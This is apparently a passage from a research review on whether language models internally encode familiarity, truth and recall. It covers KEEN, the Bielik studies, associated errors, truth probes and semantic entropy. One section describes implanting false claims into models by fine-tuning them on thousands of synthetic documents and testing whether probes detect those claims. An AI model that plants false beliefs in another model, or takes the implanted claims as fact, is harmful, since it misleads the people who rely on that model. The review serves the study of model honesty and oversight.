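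KEEN did much better than the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. KEEN also predicted the share of correct claims in biographies that two of the models wrote, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. It still did better when Gottesman and Geva used the logarithm of page views instead, but for one model's biographies the difference was only 0.66 for KEEN against 0.65 for page views.

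KEEN may partly measure the subject's category. When Gottesman and Geva translated the hidden states into vocabulary words, "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" were among the words that raised KEEN's predicted accuracy. Pythia 12B answered 35% of questions correctly for the average subject, but 54–67% for four subjects with a strong "Senator" signal. A probe could learn that models tend to answer accurately about politicians and films without measuring how much a model has learned about a particular one.

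The KEEN score also rose as the model learned more about a subject. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 16 percentage points and the subject's KEEN score by 18.

Meanwhile, the model got worse at answering questions about other subjects. For 85 of these, accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, but the average KEEN score barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva then took the hidden states for these names from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the network, skipping most of the later layers, and accuracy returned almost to its original level. The model still encoded the facts but could no longer recall them in the normal way, and KEEN had measured only whether they were encoded.

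### Famous, obscure and invented names

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared familiarity with accuracy more directly, using four Polish models from the Bielik family. Each model received one-sentence questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The famous athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, and Brzezinka invented names like "Roman Lewandowicz."

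The study used an ordinary probe and a simpler measure that does not have to be fitted to labelled examples. The simpler measure is based on the idea that recalling something familiar should concentrate activity in a few of the network's units, while an unfamiliar name should spread it out. If unit *i* has activity *a_i*, its share is *p_i* = *a_i*²/Σ*a_j*², and concentration is Σ*p_i*². This equals 1 if a single unit is active and 1/*n* if *n* units are equally active. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares, another measure of spread, and reported whichever of the two worked better.

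Both methods separated famous from invented names almost perfectly in all four groups, with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00 for the spread of activity and 0.99–1.00 for the probe. Choosing the best of dozens of layers inflates such figures, so Brzezinka repeated the whole procedure with randomly shuffled labels. The measured values are far above the AUROCs from shuffled labels, which averaged about 0.65 and exceeded 0.70–0.74 in 5% of runs.

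The table compares familiarity with accuracy for the 42 famous athletes. An athlete counts only if all five of the model's sampled answers were correct. The lenient grading allowed harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, but not invented achievements.

| Model size | Probe AUROC, famous against invented | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
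| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separates famous from invented athletes as well as the largest does, but it rarely describes a famous athlete without an error. In a typical mistake, it identifies the athlete correctly but adds a title they never won.

The familiarity signal did not reliably predict these mistakes. Brzezinka compared famous athletes whom a model described correctly with famous athletes about whom it made errors. Eight comparisons had enough athletes in both groups. The spread of activity had an AUROC of 0.68–0.78, compared with 0.67–0.82 for shuffled labels. A new probe trained to predict the errors scored between 0.58 and 0.93. Its best result, for the largest model, may reflect a weak signal, but that comparison included only nine athletes about whom the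 model made errors.

The Bielik models almost never acted on the signal. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. The prompt required a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals but didn't rule them out. Given the same questions, Gemma-4-12B refused on all five attempts for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

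### Do invented names just look different?

Invented names may differ from real ones in length, spelling or how naturally their parts fit together. A probe could then reach a high AUROC by detecting odd names, even if it measured nothing about the model's memory.

Ferrando and colleagues considered a related explanation, that their latents respond only to how predictable a token is. In ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between the latents' activity and the probability the model gave each token. This is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems, because the latents were active on less than 3% of tokens, so the correlation would be small even if those tokens were much less predictable than average. Tokens where the unknown latents were active did tend to have lower probabilities.

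The Bielik study tested for surface differences in three ways. The number of tokens in a name separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of only 0.61–0.68, so length can't explain the result. Leaving out the invented names didn't weaken the signal. The spread of activity separated famous from obscure real athletes with an AUROC of 0.97–1.00, which is the study's strongest evidence that the signal reflects familiarity.

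The third comparison did find a surface difference. Obscure and invented athletes should be about equally unfamiliar, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.82–0.91. The spread of activity gave an AUROC of 0.70–0.82, and shuffled labels can produce scores close to the low end of that range. The models may have been slightly familiar with some of the obscure athletes, but the invented names probably also looked different.

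Brzezinka's follow-up measured how well spelling alone distinguishes real names from invented ones. It used 1,200 real Polish names, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia popularity, and 240 invented ones with similar token counts. A classifier given only the letters separated the two with an AUROC of 0.79. Probes on the hidden states of the largest model in each of four families reached 0.86–0.93. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond spelling, but the probes' margin over the spelling classifier is much smaller than their margin over chance (0.5).

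The popularity levels allow a test using only real names, so it doesn't matter whether the invented names look normal. If a probe measures familiarity, its score should rise with a name's fame. In Bielik-11B, the rank correlation between the score and page views was 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, two families that don't specialize in Polish, it was at most 0.11. Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers for only 7 of 240 real names, yet its probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86. Spelling could account for much of that result.

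Further training on Polish text strengthened the link with fame. The correlation was 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo and 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, a version of the same model with this extra training. In a similar pair based on Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.19 to 0.36. Both models in each pair had the same network design and were tested on the same names, so the increase must come from the extra training.

The wording of the question can also distort a probe's results. In the first Bielik study, questions about people began with the Polish for "Who is" and questions about cities with "What is". A probe trained on cities did poorly on athletes in one model, with an AUROC of 0.64, although probes trained on one group of people worked almost perfectly on another. When Brzezinka asked about cities and writers in the same words, a probe trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities. Probes trained on cities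 still did less well on writers, with AUROCs of 0.82–0.98, for reasons the study does not establish.

### Why a familiar name leaves the fact open

There is strong evidence that models register whether a name is familiar. Different methods found the signal in models from several developers, it appears even when all the names are real, and changing it affects whether models refuse to answer. But the signal need not depend on which fact a user asks for. In the sentence "This document describes Napoleon", the network computes the hidden state at "Napoleon" before it reads any question, so KEEN's prediction is the same for every question. Gottesman and Geva give the example of a score that predicts 55% accuracy on questions about Napoleon. That score can't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. The hidden state may contain more detail, but KEEN reduces it to one number.

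A signal that only detects familiar names can still look like a good detector of wrong answers. Suppose half the questions a model gets are about famous people and half are about obscure people, and it answers 50% of the first group and 5% of the second correctly. A signal that perfectly separates the two groups, but carries no other information, detects wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.78. Among questions about famous people alone, its AUROC is 0.5.

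This explains why the two Polish studies seem to disagree. The first study looked only at famous athletes, and familiarity did not reliably predict wrong answers. The follow-up included real names at every level of fame, and the familiarity probe for Bielik-11B predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76.

The same problem affects a comparison with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. Brzezinka reports that semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78–0.87 where the spread of activity failed. But the semantic entropy figures cover all 126 athletes, including the invented ones, while the spread of activity figures cover only the 42 famous ones, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better at finding errors about familiar people.

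Ferrando and colleagues looked for a later signal, at the last token before the answer, when the model has processed the whole question. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, one latent separated wrong from correct answers about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. A signal at this point could depend on the particular fact requested, but the questions covered both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and familiarity alone could produce an AUROC of that size.

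Thousands of training documents might discuss a physicist's research while only one obituary gives her date of birth. Her name would be familiar whether or not the weights retained the date, so in a model that works like Claude 3.5 Haiku, it could suppress the default refusal in both cases. The same applies to associated errors, where the subject is usually familiar. To find out whether a model registers that a date is missing, researchers have to compare facts it can and can't recall about the same person.

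## Can a model tell a true association from a strong but false one?

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide false answers into associated errors, which depend heavily on the subject of the question, and unassociated errors, which don't. A signal of familiarity can't flag an associated error, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Flagging it would require a difference inside the model between true associations and false ones of similar strength. The researchers looked for such a difference in two models and found little.

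### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues turned facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They used only four relations (father, mother, spouse and date of birth) so that each sentence would have one easily checked answer. Two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, completed every sentence with the tokens to which they assigned the highest probability.

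The sorting relies on an account of recall that Geva and colleagues published in 2023. Early layers add information about a person to the hidden states at that person's name. In the middle layers, attention heads copy this information to the last token of the prompt, and later layers extract the requested fact from it. Cheang and colleagues block the copying and compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

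JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), with *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2,

where *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Measured in bits, it is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no possible outcome in common.

An error counts as associated if blocking changes the output by more than it does on average across all correct answers. Otherwise it counts as unassociated.

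| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About 15% of the errors were associated. The method doesn't check whether the training text links the person to the false answer. If a model guesses a father's name from the subject's surname, that guess also depends on the subject, so it could count as associated even if the model has stored nothing about the family. Obama and Chicago are only an illustration, because none of the questions asked for a birthplace.

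### The same route to true and false answers

The models' internal states were similar for associated errors and correct answers. In Llama, the hidden states at the subject's name were about equally large for both, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers for unassociated errors.

The difference was greater at the last token of the prompt. Cheang and colleagues compared hidden states by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. At layer 25 of Llama, the average similarity was about 0.5 among unassociated errors, but about 0.2 among associated errors and correct answers. When little information about the person reaches the end of the prompt, the hidden state there mostly reflects the wording of the question, which is the same for everybody. The model also spread its probability over many names or dates for unassociated errors,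 but concentrated it on a few for associated errors and correct answers.

Associated errors were also mainly about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Llama therefore made fewer errors about the most popular people, but about 29% of those errors were associated errors, which resemble recall, compared with about 1% for the least popular group.

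### Which errors the detectors caught

Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors. Three were probes: one used the hidden states at the subject's name, another used the attention from the prompt's last token to the name, and the third used the hidden state at that last token. The other two used the probability of the answer and the subject's page views. For each kind of error, they trained the probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested all five detectors on 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits. The table gives the average AUROC for Llama.

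| Detector | Associated errors against correct answers | Unassociated errors against correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's results followed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.46–0.63 for associated errors and 0.81–0.92 for unassociated ones.

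Page views (bottom row) come from outside the model, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe. Much of the probes' success with these errors could therefore come from measuring how familiar the person is. Page views are useless for detecting associated errors, which means that those errors concern people about as popular as the correct answers do. Familiarity can't help a probe there, so the 0.69 is better evidence of a signal that tracks truth.

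That signal is weak but probably real, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.72. With a cut-off in the middle of the scale, the best probe caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the figures were 87% and 7.5%.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train Llama to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong. In one version, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each false answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. But it refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, slightly less than its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it to refuse on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind and 23.5% of those that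 had led to unassociated errors.

### How much the sorting builds in

The similarity that Cheang and colleagues report between correct answers and associated errors comes partly from how they sorted the errors. They call an error associated when blocking attention to the subject has a large effect, so associated errors will depend on that attention, as correct answers do. They acknowledge this and cite two other interventions as independent support. Corrupting the hidden states at the subject's name, or at the last token, also had a large effect on both correct answers and associated errors, and a smaller effect on unassociated errors.

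These interventions are less independent than they seem because they affect the same route. If an answer depends on information that attention copies from the subject's name, corrupting that information before it is copied should have much the same effect as preventing the copying.

The sorting is probably also more likely to class an error as associated when the model is confident in it. Suppose a model gives each of 365 dates an equal probability, and blocking leaves those probabilities unchanged. The divergence is zero, and the error counts as unassociated. If the model gives 90% to one false date, and blocking spreads the probability evenly, the divergence is about 0.75 out of a possible 1. So the probability of the answer may fail to detect associated errors partly because the sorting selected high-probability errors.

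The results for the probes are harder to explain this way. Cheang and colleagues trained them to separate associated errors from correct answers, and the probes could have used any consistent difference in the hidden states. Still, a weak result doesn't prove the hidden states contain little information about that difference. The training sets were small for hidden states of about 4,000 numbers, and the best probe used only the last layer, although other studies often find more information about truth in the middle layers.

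Cheang and colleagues have since weakened their claim. In the first version of their paper, *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025), they concluded that models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states". In the revised version's title, they say that internal states "mainly" reflect recall rather than truthfulness, which fits an AUROC of 0.69 better.

### Earlier evidence for a signal of truth

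Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had already reported, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, that hidden states reveal whether a statement is true. They argued that a model needs this information to continue a text well. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception, while one that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets.

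They tested the idea on 6,084 statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by replacing a value in a true one with another from the same table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a small neural network on five topics to classify statements as true or false from the model's hidden states, then tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples and comparing its probabilities for "true" and "false" was 54% accurate.

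Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got closely matching results, but they criticized the choice of false statements. Many were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", and a model would be unlikely to write them. A classifier could do well on such a test by measuring how plausible a statement is, which would not help it detect a strong but false association. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, their version of the classifier had an AUROC of about 0.77 but an accuracy of only 64%. They also built more realistic tests from false statements that the model rated as probable and from the model's own answers to questions. They conclude that detecting errors in a model's own text remains difficult.

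In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied answers that the models generated themselves. They found that probes work best on the tokens that contain the answer. If a model responds "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is "Hartford" rather than the end of the sentence. For a chat version of Mistral 7B on trivia questions, a probe on the answer itself had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the full response, 0.76 at the end of the question, and 0.75 for the best score based on token probabilities.

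Cheang and colleagues probed the prompt, before the model had written an answer, so they may have missed a stronger signal. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) proposes two separate signals of truth, one that depends on information flowing from the question and one contained in the answer itself. If that's right, a probe on the prompt can't detect the second. But Orgad and colleagues' trivia questions covered both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, so their AUROC of 0.85 doesn't show how well their probe handles associated errors.

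### Whether truth probes work on new material

If models had a single internal marker of truth, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on others. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the rest. Most probes beat chance, but they rarely beat a score based only on token probabilities. They transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) attributes a model's internal representation of truth to superficial resemblance.

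Negation is a simple example of the problem. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." By layer 4, the probes separated true statements of this kind from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that detects whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake, because a negated statement is true when they don't.

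In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise questions the view that probes can't handle negation, and suggests that the model matters more than the type of probe. So some failures to generalize may come from testing the wrong layer or a weak model. But Poulis and colleagues found that for statements requiring arithmetic or counting several cities, truth became readable only in later layers, and the probes were less reliable when the model had to store intermediate results.

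A probe that succeeds on negated statements must measure more than how well two names go together. That doesn't settle the case of Obama and Chicago, because the false statements about cities used pairs with no special link. A good test would use pairs that are strongly linked, but not by the relation the statement claims.

### Why repeated sampling misses a stable error

Another approach ignores the hidden states and relies on the fact that invented answers often change from one attempt to the next. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures this variation. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

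SE = −Σ *p_c* log₂ *p_c*,

where *p_c* is the probability of group *c*. A simple version estimates this probability by the group's share of the samples. If a model gives ten different birthdays in ten attempts, the semantic entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If it answers "Chicago" ten times, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers of "Honolulu".

Cheang and colleagues tested a similar measure on both kinds of error. They sampled five answers to each of 200 questions per category and scored how consistent the five answers were in meaning. In both models, this score detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84 and associated errors with an AUROC of 0.62.

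Taking more samples can make an estimate of the model's probabilities as precise as needed, but it can't show whether the most probable answer is true. In a well-calibrated model, about 5% of the answers that appear in 95% of samples are wrong, and sampling can't distinguish them from the correct ones. This error rate may be higher in post-trained models, which are not reliably calibrated.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognize several patterns in those answers from the hidden states of just one. The probes were good at recognizing questions to which a model gives more than ten different answers, with AUROCs of 0.84–0.90 across four models. For questions where the model repeats the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59–0.67. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding and doesn't rely on their way of sorting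 errors.

Orgad and colleagues got a more favourable result when they used their error-detecting probe to choose the best of the 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. The competing answers concern the same person or thing, so familiarity with the subject can't explain why the probe selected the correct one. The method works only when the right answer is among the samples, so in these cases the model could already produce it.

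### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, separate whether a model can give the right answer from how certain it is of a wrong one. To test the first, they asked each question six times, five of them with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They counted the fact as known if all six answers were correct, and as unknown if none was. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between.

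When asked the known questions again with different instructions, the models got 4–14% of them wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, first answered correctly that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear. After an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

To check how they had sorted the errors, Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' hidden states in the direction that separates correct answers from errors. On one set of trivia questions, this corrected 13–21% of the errors about known facts but only 5–7% of those about unknown ones. The difference makes sense if the shift only helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

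Many of the errors about known facts were also confident. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely one, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated errors from correct answers. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9–43% of the errors counted as certain. By semantic entropy, the share was 11–20% for the base version of Mistral 7B and 23–31% for its chat version. Different prompts tended to produce confident errors on the same questions, so these errors weren't just random noise.

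Methods that abstain when a model is uncertain caught far fewer of these confident errors than of errors in general. Probes on the hidden states lost much less accuracy on them. Adding extra confident errors to a probe's training data helped a little more, but many errors still went undetected.

This seems to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' results, where probes did badly on errors that closely resemble recall. The results may differ because the two teams studied different errors. In Simhi and colleagues' experiment, the model could always give the right answer under another prompt, so its hidden states might contain traces of both answers. Cheang and colleagues asked each question only once when they sorted the errors, and in some cases the model may never have stored the true answer. A probe might detect a conflict between a stored fact and a false answer, but no such conflict would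 exist if the weights held only the false association.

### When a surname predicts the answer

A false answer can also come from a pattern that usually holds. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this by inventing 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability *ρ*, and otherwise the researchers picked it at random. An attribute is therefore unrelated to the surname when *ρ* is 0 and can usually be predicted from it when *ρ* is 0.9. They trained small GPT-2-style models on half the people, using 50 differently worded texts about each.

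The detectors included a linear probe and several measures of uncertainty. Some worked well when *ρ* was 0, but nearly all got much worse as it rose to 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights. They also trained models to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in the training text. As the link with surnames grew stronger, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about people who were in it. Models with a billion weights did no better than those with 100 million.

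When *ρ* is 0.9, guessing from the surname is right at least 90% of the time even for a new person, so high confidence is reasonable. The guess is wrong when the person's attribute doesn't follow the pattern, and nothing in the name shows when that happens. A detector might still register that the model is guessing rather than recalling, but it couldn't identify the wrong guesses.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified learner that fits its training data exactly. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, and the size of the learner's output serves as its confidence. In one region of inputs, a pattern predicts the label correctly 99% of the time, and in another the labels are random. With enough data, the learner's confidence on new inputs is about 0.98 in the first region and nearly 0 in the second. Any confidence cut-off below 0.98 therefore classifies new inputs in the first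 region as memorized. The learner labels about 99% of these inputs correctly, so the theorem shows that inference can be mistaken for memory, not that the learner is often wrong.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often Wikipedia articles mention both the names in the question and the model's answer. When this overlap was high, models including GPT-5 rated their answers as more certain and gave them more consistently. In two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, most detectors did barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. Overlap is only a rough measure, because names also appear together when the model's answer is true. But measuring it doesn't require blocking attention, so these results support Cheang and colleagues without the circularity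 in their sorting.

### When the training text repeats a falsehood

The problems described so far could arise even if the training text were entirely true. If the text repeats a false claim, a model may store it just as it would store a fact. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that when sources conflict, models tend to adopt the claim that appears more often or comes from sources that look more trustworthy. When a model has stored a false claim, a signal of recall would still be accurate, because the model really is recalling its training text. Guo and Li's theory can't address this case because it treats everything in the training text as true.

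Researchers can study such falsehoods by implanting them in a model. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each set, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible reports of recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

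The model used most of the implanted claims in new situations. For instance, after training on the cake documents, it applied the higher temperature when writing software for a smart oven. It usually kept to a claim through several turns of counterarguments from another model, though it was more likely to drop the least plausible ones. Longer reasoning did little to correct the claims. In a similar experiment, Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but the model still chose 450°F.

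Slocum and colleagues then tested whether probes could detect the falsehoods. They trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge and applied the probes to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classified the implanted version as true and the correct version as false. The exceptions were mainly the most obviously false claims.

Probes also tended to classify a claim as true when the researchers asserted it in the prompt without training the model on it. But the model often abandoned such claims when challenged. An ordinary truth probe may therefore partly measure whether the current text presents a claim as true, even if the model would abandon that claim when challenged.

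Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any single direction in the hidden states could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 true claims that needed no implanting. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. One of those five falsehoods was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.

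Even where these probes succeeded, the model may not have represented the claims as false. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have detected the documents' style. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on such documents biases a model's hidden states towards the implanted subject. Using fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, reduced this trace but also affected how far the model adopted the false claim. A misconception scattered thinly through trillions of tokens of pretraining text might leave no such trace.

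A false claim also seems harder to tell from a true one when it contradicts less of the training text. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much of the physics there, while a false claim about a golfer's decision conflicts with little beyond reports of that decision. A false date of birth would conflict with even less. Slocum and colleagues didn't implant birthdays, but the claims their strictest probes missed were the ones most like arbitrary facts.

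## Does a model register whether it recalled, worked out or guessed an answer?

Even a perfect truth probe could not show how a model reached a correct answer. When a model answers that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, it may have recalled her birthplace or guessed from her Swedish-sounding name. Several teams have found many differences inside models between recalling an answer, working it out and guessing it, but most of their comparisons also changed the kind of name or question.

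### Four ways to complete a sentence

Saynova and colleagues built PRISM, a procedure that collects examples of four cases for a particular model. In generic completion, the next word isn't a fact. In guesswork, the model gives an answer of the right type, such as a city, but changes it when the wording changes. In recall by rule of thumb, it relies on a surface cue, such as how a name sounds. In exact recall, it retrieves a stored fact.

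The researchers applied PRISM to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. The factual cases cover seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and field of work. Each relation has several wordings, and the researchers recorded the model's three most likely next tokens for each wording. An answer counts as confident if it is among those three for at least five wordings. The examples in the table are from GPT-2 XL, and the popularity scores come from 2019 Wikipedia page views.

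| Case | Subject | Rule for the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic completion | Subject of a Wikipedia article | Not a name, date or other fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" *the* |
| Guesswork | Real, popularity of 1,000 or less | Right type, but in the top three for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" *Ohio* (correct: Philadelphia) |
| Rule of thumb | Invented | Confident, with one kind of surface cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" *Japan* |
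| Exact recall | Real, popularity of at least 1,000 | Confident and correct, with no surface cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" *Singapore* |

Three filters check for surface cues. One flags answers that repeat part of the subject, as when GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". Another asks the model where the name is common and flags the answer if it is among the ten most likely replies. A third replaces the name with a word like "he" or "she" and flags the answer if the model still ranks it in the top ten.

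Saynova and colleagues also ran the filters on 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study recall. The filters flagged 510 of them. Only about 478 (40%) had a popular subject and no surface cue, so many of the correct answers may not involve exact recall.

### Which layers and words matter

Causal tracing measures which parts of a network an answer depends on. Researchers run the model normally, then add noise to the subject's name, which usually lowers the probability of the original answer. They restore the network's original values at one token and layer and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

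Exact recall depended most on the last token of the name, in the middle layers. Guesswork and generic completion depended most on the last token of the prompt, in the late layers. No single place stood out for rules of thumb. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three factual cases in equal parts, the average again peaked at the name, so an average over correct answers can look like exact recall even when two-thirds of the examples are not.

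They also blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name in GPT-2 XL. The answer's probability fell by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic completion. For rules of thumb, blocking the name had little effect, and blocking the other words lowered the probability by about 20%. The small effect of blocking the name is puzzling for guesses based on a name, which must use the name somehow. The researchers blocked only nine layers at a time, so the information may have passed through other layers.

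The patterns differ enough for a small classifier to identify the case from the causal-tracing results with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. For Llama 2 7B, it correctly identified 218 of 250 examples of exact recall and 165 of 250 examples of rules of thumb. But causal tracing requires adding noise and restoring values over many runs. A model doesn't compute those measurements when it answers a question once, so the classifier's success doesn't show that the model registers the difference.

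The patterns may also partly reflect confidence. When Saynova and colleagues used less probable answers from each case, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more.

### True but not known

PRISM leaves out the case that motivates it, a correct guess from a name. Lindgren is too famous for the guesswork group, and she can't be in the rule-of-thumb group because she is a real person. If the model lists Sweden as a country where her name is common, the filter removes her from the exact-recall group too. These exclusions keep the groups clean, but they also mean that every exact-recall subject is fairly well known and every rule-of-thumb subject is invented. The classifier could separate those two groups by familiarity alone.

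A correct guess from a name is the hardest case because it has nearly every outward sign of knowledge. A truth probe should classify it as true, and the model may repeat it with confidence under any wording. The name may be familiar, and the answer depends on the name, as it does in recall and in associated errors. The guess differs from recall in how the model would have answered if the facts had been different. One test, based on Feldman's definition of memorization, is to train the model again without the texts that give Lindgren's birthplace. If it still answers "Sweden", it didn't need to remember those texts.

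Memory and guessing can also contribute to the same answer. Lindgren's name already suggests Sweden, so a memory of her birthplace adds little information, whereas a memory of a birthday supplies nearly all the information needed to answer. Recalling a guessable fact may therefore leave a much fainter trace than recalling an arbitrary one. GPT-2 XL also appears to combine memory and guessing when it links the invented "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, applying a memory of Arthur Schopenhauer to her.

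### Uncertainty that more knowledge would remove

When a model guesses a fact, it is usually uncertain about something that has a definite answer. But a model is also uncertain when many continuations are equally acceptable. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two kinds of uncertainty in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic, meaning that more knowledge would remove it. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, so a model would be uncertain about the next word however much it knew. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric.

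The probability a model gives a word doesn't show whether the model recalled, worked out or guessed the answer. In an example from Ahdritz and colleagues, a model gives 5% to "Finland" as the country where Vänern is the largest lake, which is a sign of error. It might also give 5% to "lakes" in "Sweden has beautiful lakes", but only because "cities" or "landscapes" would also fit.

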